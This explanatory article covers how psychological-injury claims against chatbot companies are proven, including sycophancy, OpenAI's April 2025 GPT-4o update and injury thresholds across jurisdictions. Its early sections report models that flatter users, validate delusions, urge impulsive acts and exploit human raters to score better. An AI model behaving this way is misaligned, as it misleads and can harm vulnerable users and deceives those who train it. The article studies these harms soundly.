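# Psychological injury from conversational AI and the evidence needed to prove it

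## What a claim of psychological injury from a chatbot has to show

In a claim of psychological injury from a chatbot, a person, or the family of someone who has died, sues the company behind an AI system for damages, alleging that conversations with the system caused mental harm. Claimants have alleged delusions, breakdowns, emotional dependence and suicide. To win, they need evidence of the harm, of the conversations, and of a causal link between the two. They also need a legal basis for holding the company liable.

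### Chatbots and their users

Conversational AI systems, or chatbots, use a language model to hold open-ended dialogue with a user. A language model learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and writes each reply by predicting how the exchange is likely to continue. Its replies can therefore look caring or authoritative with no understanding or fact-checking behind them. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), researchers in psychiatry and computer science at the University of British Columbia, make this point in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*.

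OpenAI's ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant that people use for homework, letters, computer code and advice. Makers of companion chatbots design or market them as friends, partners or characters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey written with guidance from more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), reports that some companions have tens of millions of active users. It includes a poll of 404 regular companion users, who most often said they came back for enjoyment and curiosity.

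The distinction is about how products are designed, and people don't always use them as designed. Bengio and colleagues also cite research on people who slid into a relationship with an ordinary assistant while using it for work. The distinction still matters somewhat in a lawsuit, because a company that sells an artificial partner will struggle to argue that it never expected users to become attached.

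The number of people exposed is very large. CTV News reported that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, and that OpenAI announced at the end of July that it had passed one billion active users. By September the company's weekly figure was 1.2 billion, according to *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026), from the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ. The number of separate people is probably lower because one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes.

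### Properties that bear on mental health

Most of the concern starts with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. It arises partly because developers train models by rewarding responses that people rate highly, and people tend to like agreement. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes models that exploit the quirks of human raters to look better without being better. Olisaeloka and colleagues cite research in which leading models validated users 50% more than humans did, including in potentially harmful situations. A sycophantic chatbot may invent facts to support a user's belief when a friend or clinician would at some point express doubt.

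Memory can also strengthen the effect. Many chatbots carry details from one chat into the next, so in March the chatbot can treat a theory the user suggested in January as already agreed. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad increase. Very long conversations may have a similar effect, because the model predicts its next reply from the conversation so far, which by then may be mostly enthusiastic agreement.

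A human-like persona, with a name, a warm tone and apparent feelings, also encourages some users to treat the chatbot as a conscious being. Warmth may reduce accuracy. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers retrained models to sound warmer, and the models' rate of errors, such as endorsing false beliefs or conspiracy theories, rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. Finally, a chatbot is always available, so it will answer at four in the morning, when friends are asleep and a sleepless user may be least able to judge the answer.

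Olisaeloka and colleagues propose that these properties could combine with loneliness, stress and existing vulnerability in a cycle that feeds delusions. They call this mechanism provisional and have not tested it. None of the properties is obviously a defect. Constant availability, for instance, is one reason specialist mental-health chatbots seem to help some people with depression.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

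The best-documented case of sycophancy in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday, its staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

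OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the update as "overly flattering or agreeable". A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company acknowledged that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

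The same account explains the likely cause. OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its responses with several "reward signals" and making high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update.

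The episode lasted about five days, so someone whose delusions grew over three months cannot blame the update for all of them. But the rollback did not rid the model of sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time before April, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model as known for a people-pleasing style that some users had grown attached to.

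Those users protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It permanently removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) reported that by then only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day and most use had moved to GPT-5.2. ChatGPT's models have changed several times since, and the current ones are GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI announced in November 2026 (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Within days, OpenAI released a version of Sol tuned for everyday conversation, according to Europa Press (*OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas*, 2026).

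Because of this turnover, the product a claimant used may no longer exist in the same form by the time of a trial. OpenAI's help page, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, states that programmers can still use GPT-4o through the company's programming interface. But an expert who tests it there works without ChatGPT's own instructions or the claimant's stored memories.

### The four links of a claim

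A claimant has to establish four things:

1. Injury: the person suffered a kind of harm for which the law gives compensation.
2. Exposure: the person had the conversations in question, with the defendant's product.
3. Causation: the conversations brought about the injury or made it worse.
4. Legal responsibility: the company is answerable for it, for example because it was careless or sold a defective product.

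An invented case shows what each involves. Martin, a 46-year-old surveyor, starts using a general-purpose chatbot in January to check calculations about tidal power. By February he is writing to it for five hours a night and believes that he has discovered a limitless source of energy. The chatbot has called the idea revolutionary and helped him draft letters to government ministers. In March he almost stops sleeping and quits his job. In early April his sister takes him to hospital, where doctors admit him and diagnose a manic episode (a period of abnormally high mood and energy) with delusions. Martin's father died the previous November, and an uncle has bipolar disorder, an illness that involves such episodes.

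Real reports can closely resemble this. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a man with no previous psychiatric diagnosis who used ChatGPT for his son's school assignment and became convinced within three weeks that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. He has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT caused his delusions.

Injury is the easiest part of Martin's case to prove, because he has a diagnosis. English negligence law generally requires a recognisable psychiatric injury, meaning a disorder that medicine recognises. If Martin had spent his savings on a useless invention and felt humiliated, but never fallen ill, he would have suffered emotional distress, which is usually not enough under English law. His doctors would also have to say when the illness began. If he was already becoming manic in December, before the first chat, he could claim at most that the chatbot made an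 existing illness worse.

Martin's best evidence of exposure is the conversation log, the stored record of what he and the chatbot wrote, ideally with times and the model version. Showing that he used a chatbot for three months is not enough. His lawyers would check who first called the idea revolutionary, and whether the praise continued after he mentioned that he had not slept. They may also find passages that hurt the claim, such as repeated advice to see a doctor. If Martin deleted his chats, or took one chatbot's praise to a competitor's product for a second opinion, it is harder to establish which product exposed him to what.

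Causation involves two questions. General causation is whether conversations of this kind can cause or worsen such an illness in people at all. Individual causation is whether they did so in Martin, and courts usually ask whether he would have fallen ill when he did, and as badly, without them. His bereavement, family history and lack of sleep are other possible explanations. Martin may also have written to the chatbot all night because he was already ill, since mania makes people sleepless, talkative and full of grand plans. Olisaeloka and colleagues accept that possibility, and also that early symptoms may drive heavy use, which then aggravates the symptoms. Such a loop would not necessarily defeat the claim, because the law does not generally require a defendant's product to be the only cause.

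Proving that a chatbot caused an injury does not establish that the company is legally responsible. A film might set off a psychotic episode in a susceptible viewer without the studio having done anything wrong. Depending on the kind of claim, Martin would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, that its product was defective, or that it failed to give a warning it should have given. OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update is relevant as evidence of what the company knew about sycophancy and when, but it contains no finding that any user became ill.

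People can easily treat evidence for one link as evidence for another. A log of a chatbot telling a sleepless man that he will save the world is alarming, and it may be strong proof of exposure and even of carelessness. But the log alone does not establish that he would have stayed well if the chatbot had answered differently.

### More likely than not

In a civil case the claimant has to prove each of these things on the balance of probabilities, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. The court must find each one more than 50% likely, so the claimant loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. A criminal conviction needs much stronger proof, beyond reasonable doubt. A civil judge who thinks it 55% likely that the chatbot caused Martin's illness will normally treat causation as established and will not cut the damages by 45%.

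Courts apply the standard to each element separately, and in practice they do not multiply the probabilities together. If each of the four links in Martin's case were 70% likely and independent of the others, he could win even though the chance that all four hold would be only about 24% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Legal theorists have argued over this "conjunction problem" for decades.

Scientific proof works differently. Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant if data at least as extreme would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. This does not mean that the effect is 95% likely to be real, so the 5% threshold cannot be compared directly with the court's 50%.

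Courts and scientists also have different purposes. Scientists can wait for another study, and a false finding can mislead years of later research, so it makes sense for them to leave a question open. A judge has to decide for one side on the evidence available, and wrongly refusing compensation is roughly as bad as wrongly awarding it. So a court could reasonably find for Martin while epidemiologists, who study the causes of illness in populations, still regard the general question as unsettled. Martin could also lose because his own mania began in December, even if research established that chatbots can trigger mania.

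On that general question, Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that systematic studies were lacking and that there was no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health condition. But they cited early research suggesting that chatbots might amplify delusional thinking in already vulnerable people. A defendant can fairly quote the finding of no clear evidence, but it is weak evidence that chatbots are harmless because it largely reflects the lack of studies.

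Individual stories cannot show that chatbots cause psychological injury, because so many people use chatbots that some would become ill anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 adults in 10,000 have a first psychotic episode each year whatever software they use. Among 1.2 billion users, that would be 240,000 people a year, many of whom would have talked to a chatbot in the weeks before, some of them about their delusions. If chatbots raised that rate by a tenth, they would cause 24,000 additional cases a year, which would be a serious public health problem, but the stories of those 24,000 people would read just like those of the other 240,000.

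## What the law accepts as psychological injury

Someone who breaks a leg in an accident can usually claim for the resulting pain and worry without a psychiatric diagnosis. Courts are stricter when mental harm is the only injury, as it often is when the claimant's only contact with a product was a conversation. They require the harm to reach a minimum severity, and many also limit who may claim, for instance by excluding people who learned of a relative's injury only afterwards. These rules vary by jurisdiction, so the same user could have a compensable injury in Toronto but not in London.

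### England: a recognisable psychiatric illness

The English threshold comes from *Hinz v Berry* (1970), in which Lord Denning held that the law gives no damages for grief or sorrow but does compensate "any recognisable psychiatric illness" caused by the defendant's breach of duty. Mrs Hinz was across the road with one of her children when a car hit the family's parked van, killing her husband and injuring other children. She developed a lasting depression. The court had to separate her depression from the grief she would have felt anyway, and it approved £4,000 for the illness alone.

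"Recognisable" means that an expert can identify the illness, even if nobody diagnosed it at the time. Intense fear is not enough. In *Reilly v Merseyside Regional Health Authority* (1994), the Court of Appeal refused damages to a couple who had been stuck in a hospital lift for more than an hour, because their panic and breathlessness were normal human reactions. Without a recognisable illness, a claimant can still recover damages for anxiety under the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 or for distress under the Data Protection Act 2018, but must prove harassment or a breach of data protection law.

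A claimant must have a recognisable illness, but English judges also restrict who can sue for one. A primary victim is someone whom the defendant's carelessness put in physical danger. In *Page v Smith* (1995), a man was physically unhurt in a minor car crash, but his chronic fatigue syndrome came back. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that he could claim because the other driver should have foreseen some personal injury, even if only physical injury. A secondary victim becomes ill because of what happened to someone else. In *Alcock v Chief Constable of South Yorkshire Police* (1991), relatives of people caught in the fatal crush at Hillsborough football stadium sued the police. The Lords rejected their claims, holding that a secondary victim must have a close tie of love and affection with the person harmed or endangered, and must have been present at the event or its immediate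 aftermath.

In *Paul v Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust* (2024), the Supreme Court narrowed the second category further. Two girls, aged nine and twelve, had watched their father collapse and die fourteen months after a hospital allegedly failed to diagnose his heart disease. By six to one, the justices rejected their claim and those of two other families. Dove's *Psychiatric Illness and Clinical Negligence* (2024) explains that the majority required the relative to witness an accident, meaning an unexpected and unintended event that injures someone, or risks doing so, "by violent external means", and that death from an untreated illness did not qualify. However, the court dropped the older requirements that relatives show a "sudden shock to the nervous system" and a "horrifying" event, according to Deka Chambers' *Paul v Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust* (2024), a note from the chambers of one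 of the claimants' barristers.

A chatbot user fits neither category well, because the conversation does not usually put them in physical danger and they have not watched anyone else get hurt.

### Slow exposure: the workplace stress cases

The closest model in English law is probably a claim by an employee who breaks down after months of overwork. In *Hatton v Sutherland* (2002), the Court of Appeal decided four such cases together, and Lady Justice Hale set out the rules courts still start from. The special limits from *Alcock* do not apply to these claims. The employee must have suffered an injury to health, not just stress, and the employer must have been able to foresee that kind of harm to that particular employee.

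Foreseeability therefore depends on what the employer knew. An employer can normally assume that staff can cope with the ordinary pressures of the job, unless there are plain signs of trouble. In *Walker v Northumberland County Council* (1994), a social services manager had a breakdown, returned to the same workload with little of the help his managers had promised, and had a second breakdown. The council was liable only for the second, because the first had put it on notice.

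The comparison with employers helps chatbot users in one respect, because a chatbot company's servers may hold a user's own account of five sleepless nights, while an employer may have to infer trouble from absences and mistakes. It is an open question whether a company "knows" what only its software has processed.

In other respects the comparison favours the companies. Employers owe their staff a duty of care, but it is unsettled whether a chatbot maker owes its users the same duty. Under *Hatton*, an employer that offers a confidential counselling service is unlikely to be in breach, and a company will compare its crisis-line messages to such a service. An employer also doesn't have to dismiss a willing employee for the employee's own good, so a company could argue that it need not lock out an adult who wants to keep talking. A claimant could reply that the company can change how its chatbot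 replies without locking anyone out.

The House of Lords has also limited when claimants can rely on *Page v Smith*. In *Rothwell v Chemical & Insulating Co* (2007), a man became depressed after learning that his past exposure to asbestos might one day make him ill. He lost because his employer had no reason to expect that such news would cause psychiatric illness in a person of reasonable fortitude.

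### Harm done on purpose, by words

Another English tort covers harm caused by words. In *Wilkinson v Downton* (1897), a man told Mrs Wilkinson, as a joke, that her husband was lying in a pub with both legs broken. She suffered a violent shock and weeks of illness, and the court awarded her £100.

The Supreme Court restated the tort in *Rhodes v OPO* (2015), when the former wife of the pianist James Rhodes tried to stop him publishing a memoir about his childhood sexual abuse, fearing that it would harm their son. A claimant has to prove:

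- conduct: words or acts directed at the claimant, without justification or reasonable excuse;
- intention: the defendant meant to cause physical harm or severe mental or emotional distress, and recklessness is not enough;
- consequence: physical harm or a recognised psychiatric illness.

The mother lost, partly because Rhodes had written for the public and did not want to hurt his son. A chatbot's replies go to one person, but a claimant would still have to identify someone at the company who intended to cause severe distress. A company that trained its model to please people almost certainly had no such intention. Even a victim of deliberate cruelty gets no damages under this tort unless they become ill.

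### Canada: serious and prolonged, with no diagnosis required

Canadian courts followed the English threshold until they began to move away from it in *Mustapha v Culligan of Canada* (2008). Mr Mustapha saw a dead fly, and part of another, in a sealed bottle of drinking water that he was about to install at home. He drank none of it but became obsessed with what his family might have been drinking, and developed a major depressive disorder. The trial judge awarded him about $340,000.

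The Supreme Court of Canada accepted that Mr Mustapha was seriously ill and that the company had been careless, but ruled against him because his reaction was too unusual. It held that a mental injury must be "serious and prolonged" and must go beyond the annoyances, anxieties and fears that people in society routinely accept. The defendant must also have been able to foresee the injury in a person of ordinary fortitude, meaning ordinary mental resilience. The court added that judges need not apply the fortitude rule strictly if the defendant actually knew of the claimant's sensitivity, an exception that matters for chatbots. Courts use the fortitude rule to decide whether a defendant is liable at all. Under a separate rule, a defendant who is liable must pay for a vulnerable claimant's full injury.

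In *Saadati v Moorhead* (2017), the Supreme Court dropped the diagnosis requirement. A car had hit Mr Saadati's truck. He offered no psychiatric diagnosis, but friends and family testified that he had been funny and energetic before the crash and had since become sullen and had trouble with his memory. The trial judge awarded him $100,000. An appeal court reversed the award because no expert had identified a recognised illness, but the Supreme Court restored it. McCarthy Tétrault's *The Supreme Court concludes there is no need to prove psychiatric illness* quotes the remaining threshold, which is that the injury must rise above "ordinary emotional disturbances". A judge can consider how badly the injury impaired the claimant's thinking and daily life, how long it lasted, and what treatment the claimant needed. Expert evidence can help either side but isn't required.

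### Should claimants need a diagnosis?

Defenders of the English rule worry about a flood of claims, fraud, and indeterminacy, meaning that defendants could not predict how much they might owe or to whom. Lord Steyn gave the best-known version of these arguments in *Frost v Chief Constable of South Yorkshire* (1998), in which police officers who had been at Hillsborough lost their claims. He thought it hard to draw a line between acute grief and psychiatric harm, and feared that the prospect of damages might unconsciously discourage some claimants from getting better. He also argued that wider rules would greatly increase the number of possible claimants and could impose liability out of proportion to the defendant's fault.

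The first worry is a serious one for chatbots because they have so many users. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had a miserable week because of something it wrote, 1.2 million people would have a grievance.

The Canadian court's main reply was that the ordinary elements of negligence already limit liability. *Mental Injury and Negligence Law* (Hawes, 2017) quotes Justice Brown, who lists these as a duty of care, a breach, damage, and a factual and legal link between the breach and the damage. The court also objected to treating mental injury differently from physical injury, since people with physical injuries do not have to show that their condition carries a particular label (Law Times, *No necessary relationship between reasonably foreseeable mental injury and diagnostic classification*). Psychiatrists write their manuals to guide treatment and research, and revise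 them, so a condition can gain or lose recognition while the suffering stays the same. The court trusted trial judges to weigh the evidence where fraud is a concern, as they do with whiplash or back pain.

The Canadian reply to the floodgates argument is stronger. The 1.2 million people with a miserable week would also fail the "serious and prolonged" test, so a court can reject their claims without requiring a diagnosis. The fraud argument is also weaker than it seems, since a psychiatrist relies heavily on what the patient reports. Predictability is a better reason for the English rule, because lawyers and insurers can check a claim against a published list of disorders more easily than against a judge's sense of what is serious. A claimant in Canada who goes without a diagnosis may also find it harder to prove what caused the condition, because nobody has identified it or established when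 it began.

### Australia: a diagnosis, but more room for families

The High Court of Australia decided *Tame v New South Wales* in 2002. A police officer had mistakenly recorded that a woman had a high blood alcohol level when she was in a car crash. The police corrected the mistake and apologised, but she became obsessed with the error and developed a psychotic depression. The court ruled against her because the officer could not reasonably have foreseen such a reaction.

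In *Annetts v Australian Stations*, a couple let their 16-year-old son work on a remote cattle station after the employer assured them that he would be constantly supervised. The employer sent him to work alone, and he disappeared. The parents learned by telephone that he was missing, and searchers found his body in the desert months later. An English court would probably have rejected the parents' claim because they did not see an accident. Australia's High Court allowed it, holding that claimants need not have suffered a sudden shock or directly perceived the event. It still required a recognisable psychiatric illness.

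Most Australian states then legislated on the subject. In New South Wales, the Civil Liability Act 2002 allows damages for pure mental harm only if it is a recognised psychiatric illness. The defendant must have been able to foresee that a person of normal fortitude might develop such an illness, unless the defendant knew or ought to have known that the claimant was more fragile. A person who becomes ill from shock because someone else was killed, injured or put in peril can recover damages only if they witnessed it at the scene or are a close family member of the victim.

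### The United States: severe distress can be enough

American law varies by state, but the states broadly agree on intentional infliction of emotional distress. The claimant must show that the defendant acted intentionally or recklessly, that the conduct was extreme and outrageous, and that it caused severe emotional distress. Recklessness is enough, unlike in England, and the claimant need not have a psychiatric illness. Extreme and outrageous conduct is difficult to prove because courts reserve the term for conduct beyond all bounds of decency. They also read "severe" strictly. In *Hughes v Pair* (2009), the California Supreme Court held that worry, anxiety and an upset stomach were not severe enough. In *Garcia v Character Technologies*, a mother's lawsuit over her son's death, a federal judge in Florida dismissed a claim under this tort.

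For carelessness, the states use several rules:

- Under the impact rule, the claimant must have suffered some physical contact or, in some versions, a physical illness. Florida's supreme court applied it in *R.J. v Humana* (1995) to a man who had wrongly received a diagnosis of HIV infection.
- Under the zone-of-danger rule, the defendant must have put the claimant at immediate risk of physical harm.
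- Under the bystander rule, a close relative who sees the injury happen can claim.
- Under the direct-victim rule, the claimant can sue because the defendant owed the claimant a duty that covered emotional harm, for example through a professional relationship.

California uses the last two. In *Molien v Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980), a doctor misdiagnosed a woman with syphilis and told her that her husband should be tested. The suspicion of infidelity broke up the marriage. The husband could sue as a direct victim, without physical injury, if his distress was more than a reasonable, normally constituted person could adequately cope with. Later decisions limited this to cases in which the defendant had assumed a duty to the claimant, or the law or their relationship imposed one.

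*Thing v La Chusa* (1989) requires a bystander who sues for emotional distress in California to be closely related to the victim, to be present and aware that the victim is being injured, and to suffer distress beyond what a stranger would feel. The mother in that case lost because she neither saw nor heard the car hit her son, although she was near the road and found him bleeding and unconscious moments later.

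The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarised the law in its Third Restatement, which courts often follow but need not. The Restatement allows recovery for serious emotional harm from carelessness if the defendant put the claimant in immediate bodily danger, or if the harm arose in certain activities or relationships where carelessness is especially likely to cause it. Traditional examples of the second kind are wrongly telling someone that a relative has died and mishandling a corpse. Unlike a spreadsheet assistant, a companion chatbot marketed as a partner is arguably a good candidate for that list.

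Claims for psychological injury from slow exposure are harder to win in some American courts than in England. In *Consolidated Rail v Gottshall* (1994), the US Supreme Court rejected the claim of a train dispatcher who had a breakdown after long, stressful shifts, because federal railway law followed the zone-of-danger rule and he had been in no physical danger.

### The European Union's new Directive

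The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless. Article 6 covers "death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health". The previous Directive, from 1985, mentioned only death and personal injuries. Recital 21, an explanatory paragraph in the new Directive, describes damage that is "medically recognised and medically certified", affects the victim's general state of health and could require treatment. It refers to the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases as one guide among others. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but create no rules, so "certified", which appears only in the recital, has less force than "recognised", which is also in Article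 6.

The Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, even when people use it over the internet. But recital 13 excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. Companies may argue that a chatbot's replies are information too, and could cite *Krone* (2021). In that case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product although it had printed a harmful health tip about grated horseradish. The claimant would answer that software generates a chatbot's replies as it runs, whereas a journalist wrote the tip, and that under the same recital software can cause damage "through its execution". No court has decided this question under the new Directive.

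A product is defective if it does not provide the safety the public is entitled to expect, given its foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. Under Recital 31, a manufacturer cannot avoid liability just by listing every conceivable side effect.

Claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the Directive helps them get evidence. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can have the court order the company to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. This could include internal tests for sycophancy. The company can also request evidence from the claimant, probably including medical records.

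Article 10 then sets out presumptions, each of which the company can rebut:

- The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect".
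- It presumes a defect, causation or both if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what remains unproved is at least likely.

The last presumption is the most promising for chatbot claims. Recital 48 lists machine learning as a source of complexity, and claimants do not have to explain the system's inner workings. The presumption based on typical damage is harder to use, because courts are to judge what is typical mainly from similar cases, and chatbots have no settled body of case law. Article 10 contains no presumption that the injury itself occurred.

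The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December. The 1985 rules continue to govern older products. The Directive can still cover an older chatbot if a software update substantially modifies it, because recital 40 treats such an update as a new release. Replacing the underlying model could qualify if it changes the product's risks, but a minor fix would not.

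EU countries also have to write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so and twelve countries had drafts. Seven had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, which takes effect on 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). If a country misses the deadline, a claimant generally cannot enforce the Directive itself against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but the claimant may have to sue the state instead.

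Countries will still differ afterwards, because damages for non-material losses, such as pain and suffering, depend on national law. Reed Smith also notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed softer wording than "excessive difficulties", which may make the presumption easier to invoke there.

### Four users compared

Four hypothetical people illustrate the differences. Each can prove that a chatbot company was careless or that its product was defective, and that the conversations caused the harm.

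Ruth's companion chatbot turned cold after an update and told her it had never cared for her. She cried for a week, missed two days of work and then felt better. Owen talked to a chatbot every night for five months, and a psychiatrist has diagnosed him with depression. Hanna has not worked for seven months, rarely leaves her flat and talks to almost nobody but her chatbot, but she has no diagnosis. Colin read eight months of his 16-year-old daughter's chatbot logs after a hospital admitted her with psychosis. He could not stop thinking about them, and he now has diagnosed depression.

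| Does the harm qualify? | England | Canada | New South Wales | California | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth: a week of distress | No | No | No | Almost certainly not | No |
| Owen: diagnosed depression | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hanna: impaired, undiagnosed | Only if an expert identifies an illness | Yes | Only if an expert identifies an illness | Probably | Only if medicine recognises the damage |
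| Colin: read the logs afterwards | No | Uncertain | Possibly | Very unlikely | Depends on national law |

Ruth's distress was real and the company caused it, but it does not qualify as psychological injury in any of these jurisdictions. Owen's diagnosis qualifies in all of them, though in the common-law countries the company will argue that a person of ordinary fortitude would not have become depressed. Owen has a good reply in Canada and New South Wales if he told the chatbot in his second week that he had previously been in hospital with depression, and if the court treats the company as knowing this. In California he also needs a relationship that gives rise to a duty.

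Hanna's position depends on why she has no diagnosis. If she has never seen a doctor, her lawyers will send her to one, and she may end up in Owen's position. If a psychiatrist examines her and finds severe dependence on the chatbot but no disorder that fits, she loses in England and New South Wales, however disabled she is. In Canada, her sister and her former manager could prove the injury by describing how she used to live. Under the Directive, she could make the untested argument that the International Classification of Diseases is only one guide, and that a doctor can recognise damage to her health without an exact match.

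Colin has a diagnosed illness, so the obstacle is his distance from the event. Under English law, the problem is that he saw no accident, and reading about one does not count as witnessing it. If his daughter had died, the Fatal Accidents Act 1976 would give him a fixed sum for bereavement, since she was a minor, but nothing for his depression. In California, *Thing* would bar him from recovering as a bystander, and he could sue as a direct victim only if the company had taken on a duty to him personally. Canadian courts have not settled whether relatives who learn of an injury afterwards can recover. In *Devji v Burnaby* (1999), British Columbia's Court of Appeal rejected the claims of a family who had seen their daughter's body in hospital, but that was long before *Saadati*.

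The father's best chance among the common-law systems is in New South Wales, where a parent need not have been at the scene. A court there would consider any earlier relationship between him and the company. If he had set up his daughter's account and relied on the company's promises about parental controls, his case would begin to resemble that of the Annetts parents, who had trusted an employer's assurances about their son.

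The Directive leaves relatives' claims to each country's law. German law may favour such claims. In 2022 the Federal Court of Justice considered the case of a father who became ill after learning that a man had sexually abused his young daughter when he was not present. The court held that a mental disturbance amounting to illness can count as an injury to the relative's own health, even if it is no worse than what relatives usually suffer in such cases.

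## What clinicians accept as psychological injury

Courts that require a recognisable illness rely on psychiatrists to identify one. Psychiatrists mostly work from two manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (currently DSM-5-TR) and the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* (currently ICD-11). Neither manual lists a disorder caused by chatbots, so a clinician has to decide whether a user's symptoms fit a disorder that also occurs in people who have never used a chatbot.

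### How the manuals define a mental disorder

DSM-5-TR keeps the definition of mental disorder from the 2013 edition, which *Should Behavior Harmful to Others Be a Sufficient Criterion of Mental Disorders?* quotes in full. A mental disorder is a syndrome (a set of symptoms that occur together) with a "clinically significant disturbance" in a person's thinking, emotional control or behaviour. The disturbance must reflect a dysfunction in the processes underlying mental life. An expectable response to a common stressor or loss is not a disorder. The core of ICD-11's definition is almost identical, as *Definitions and Operationalization of Mental Health Problems, Wellbeing and Participation Constructs* shows.

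Dysfunction is hard to establish because no blood test or scan detects it in most disorders. *What is a mental disorder?* (Stein, Palk and Kendler, 2021) argues that sadness after a death and anxiety about losing a job are usually appropriate responses, however unpleasant. Clinicians infer dysfunction when the reaction is excessive, severe or long-lasting, or when it disrupts the person's life.

Many symptoms, such as poor sleep and low mood, are common in healthy people. To exclude mild cases, the criteria for most disorders in DSM-5-TR also require "clinically significant distress or impairment" in social life, work or another important area. Either distress or impairment is enough, so someone who is in great distress but still goes to work can qualify. *Use of the Manual* (2022), in the Desk Reference to the Diagnostic Criteria From DSM-5-TR, describes deciding whether someone meets this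 requirement as "an inherently difficult clinical judgment" and notes that clinicians often need information from relatives.

A few disorders lack this requirement. A man with delusional disorder may be certain that he has discovered a new law of physics, yet feel well and keep his job.

The American Psychiatric Association also warns lawyers of an "imperfect fit" between clinical diagnoses and legal questions. A diagnosis alone does not establish how disabled someone is or what made them ill. Rix (2025), in *DSM and ICD classifications in medico-legal reporting*, collects cases in which experts and courts ignored these limits. In one, a psychiatrist listed "problems with employment" among a police officer's diagnoses because ICD-10, the previous revision, had a code for it. The code only records a circumstance, and the court accepted that problems with employment were not a medical condition.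 DSM-5-TR has similar codes for relationship distress and uncomplicated bereavement.

### Feelings, scores, diagnoses and functioning

Accounts of chatbot harm often fail to distinguish between a bad feeling, a raised symptom score, a diagnosis and a loss of function. Ruth cried for a week after her companion chatbot's replies became cold. This was a painful feeling, but nothing suggests she had a disorder.

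A raised score means someone reported more symptoms than most people do. A newborn's parent who sleeps badly, feels exhausted, eats irregularly and cannot concentrate could score 12 out of 27 on a standard depression questionnaire without feeling sad.

To diagnose a disorder, a clinician has to conclude that the symptoms form a recognised pattern, have lasted long enough and are not better explained by something else, such as a thyroid problem. *Use of the Manual* cautions against simply ticking off criteria.

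Loss of function is what a person can no longer do, such as hold a job, look after children or keep up friendships. Clinicians can measure it separately, for example with the World Health Organization's Disability Assessment Schedule. Many people with depression go on working. Hanna has no diagnosis, but she has lost most of her functioning. She has not worked for seven months and talks to almost nobody but her chatbot.

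The manuals allow some flexibility in diagnosing people like Hanna. *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* reports that primary care patients who fall just below a diagnostic threshold can be as distressed and disabled as patients above it. Under DSM-5-TR, a clinician may diagnose a disorder when severe and persistent symptoms fall just short of the criteria, or may record an "other specified" disorder and explain which criterion is not met. Spending all day with a chatbot would not be enough for a diagnosis unless Hanna also had recognisable symptoms, such as depressive ones.

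### Which diagnoses fit

| Diagnosis | Main requirement in DSM-5-TR | Fit with chatbot cases |
|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | Exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence | Rarely fits the user |
| Prolonged grief disorder | Death of someone close at least 12 months ago (6 months for children and adolescents) | Does not fit the loss of a chatbot |
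| Adjustment disorder | Disproportionate distress or impairment, starting within 3 months of a stressor | Fits many milder cases |
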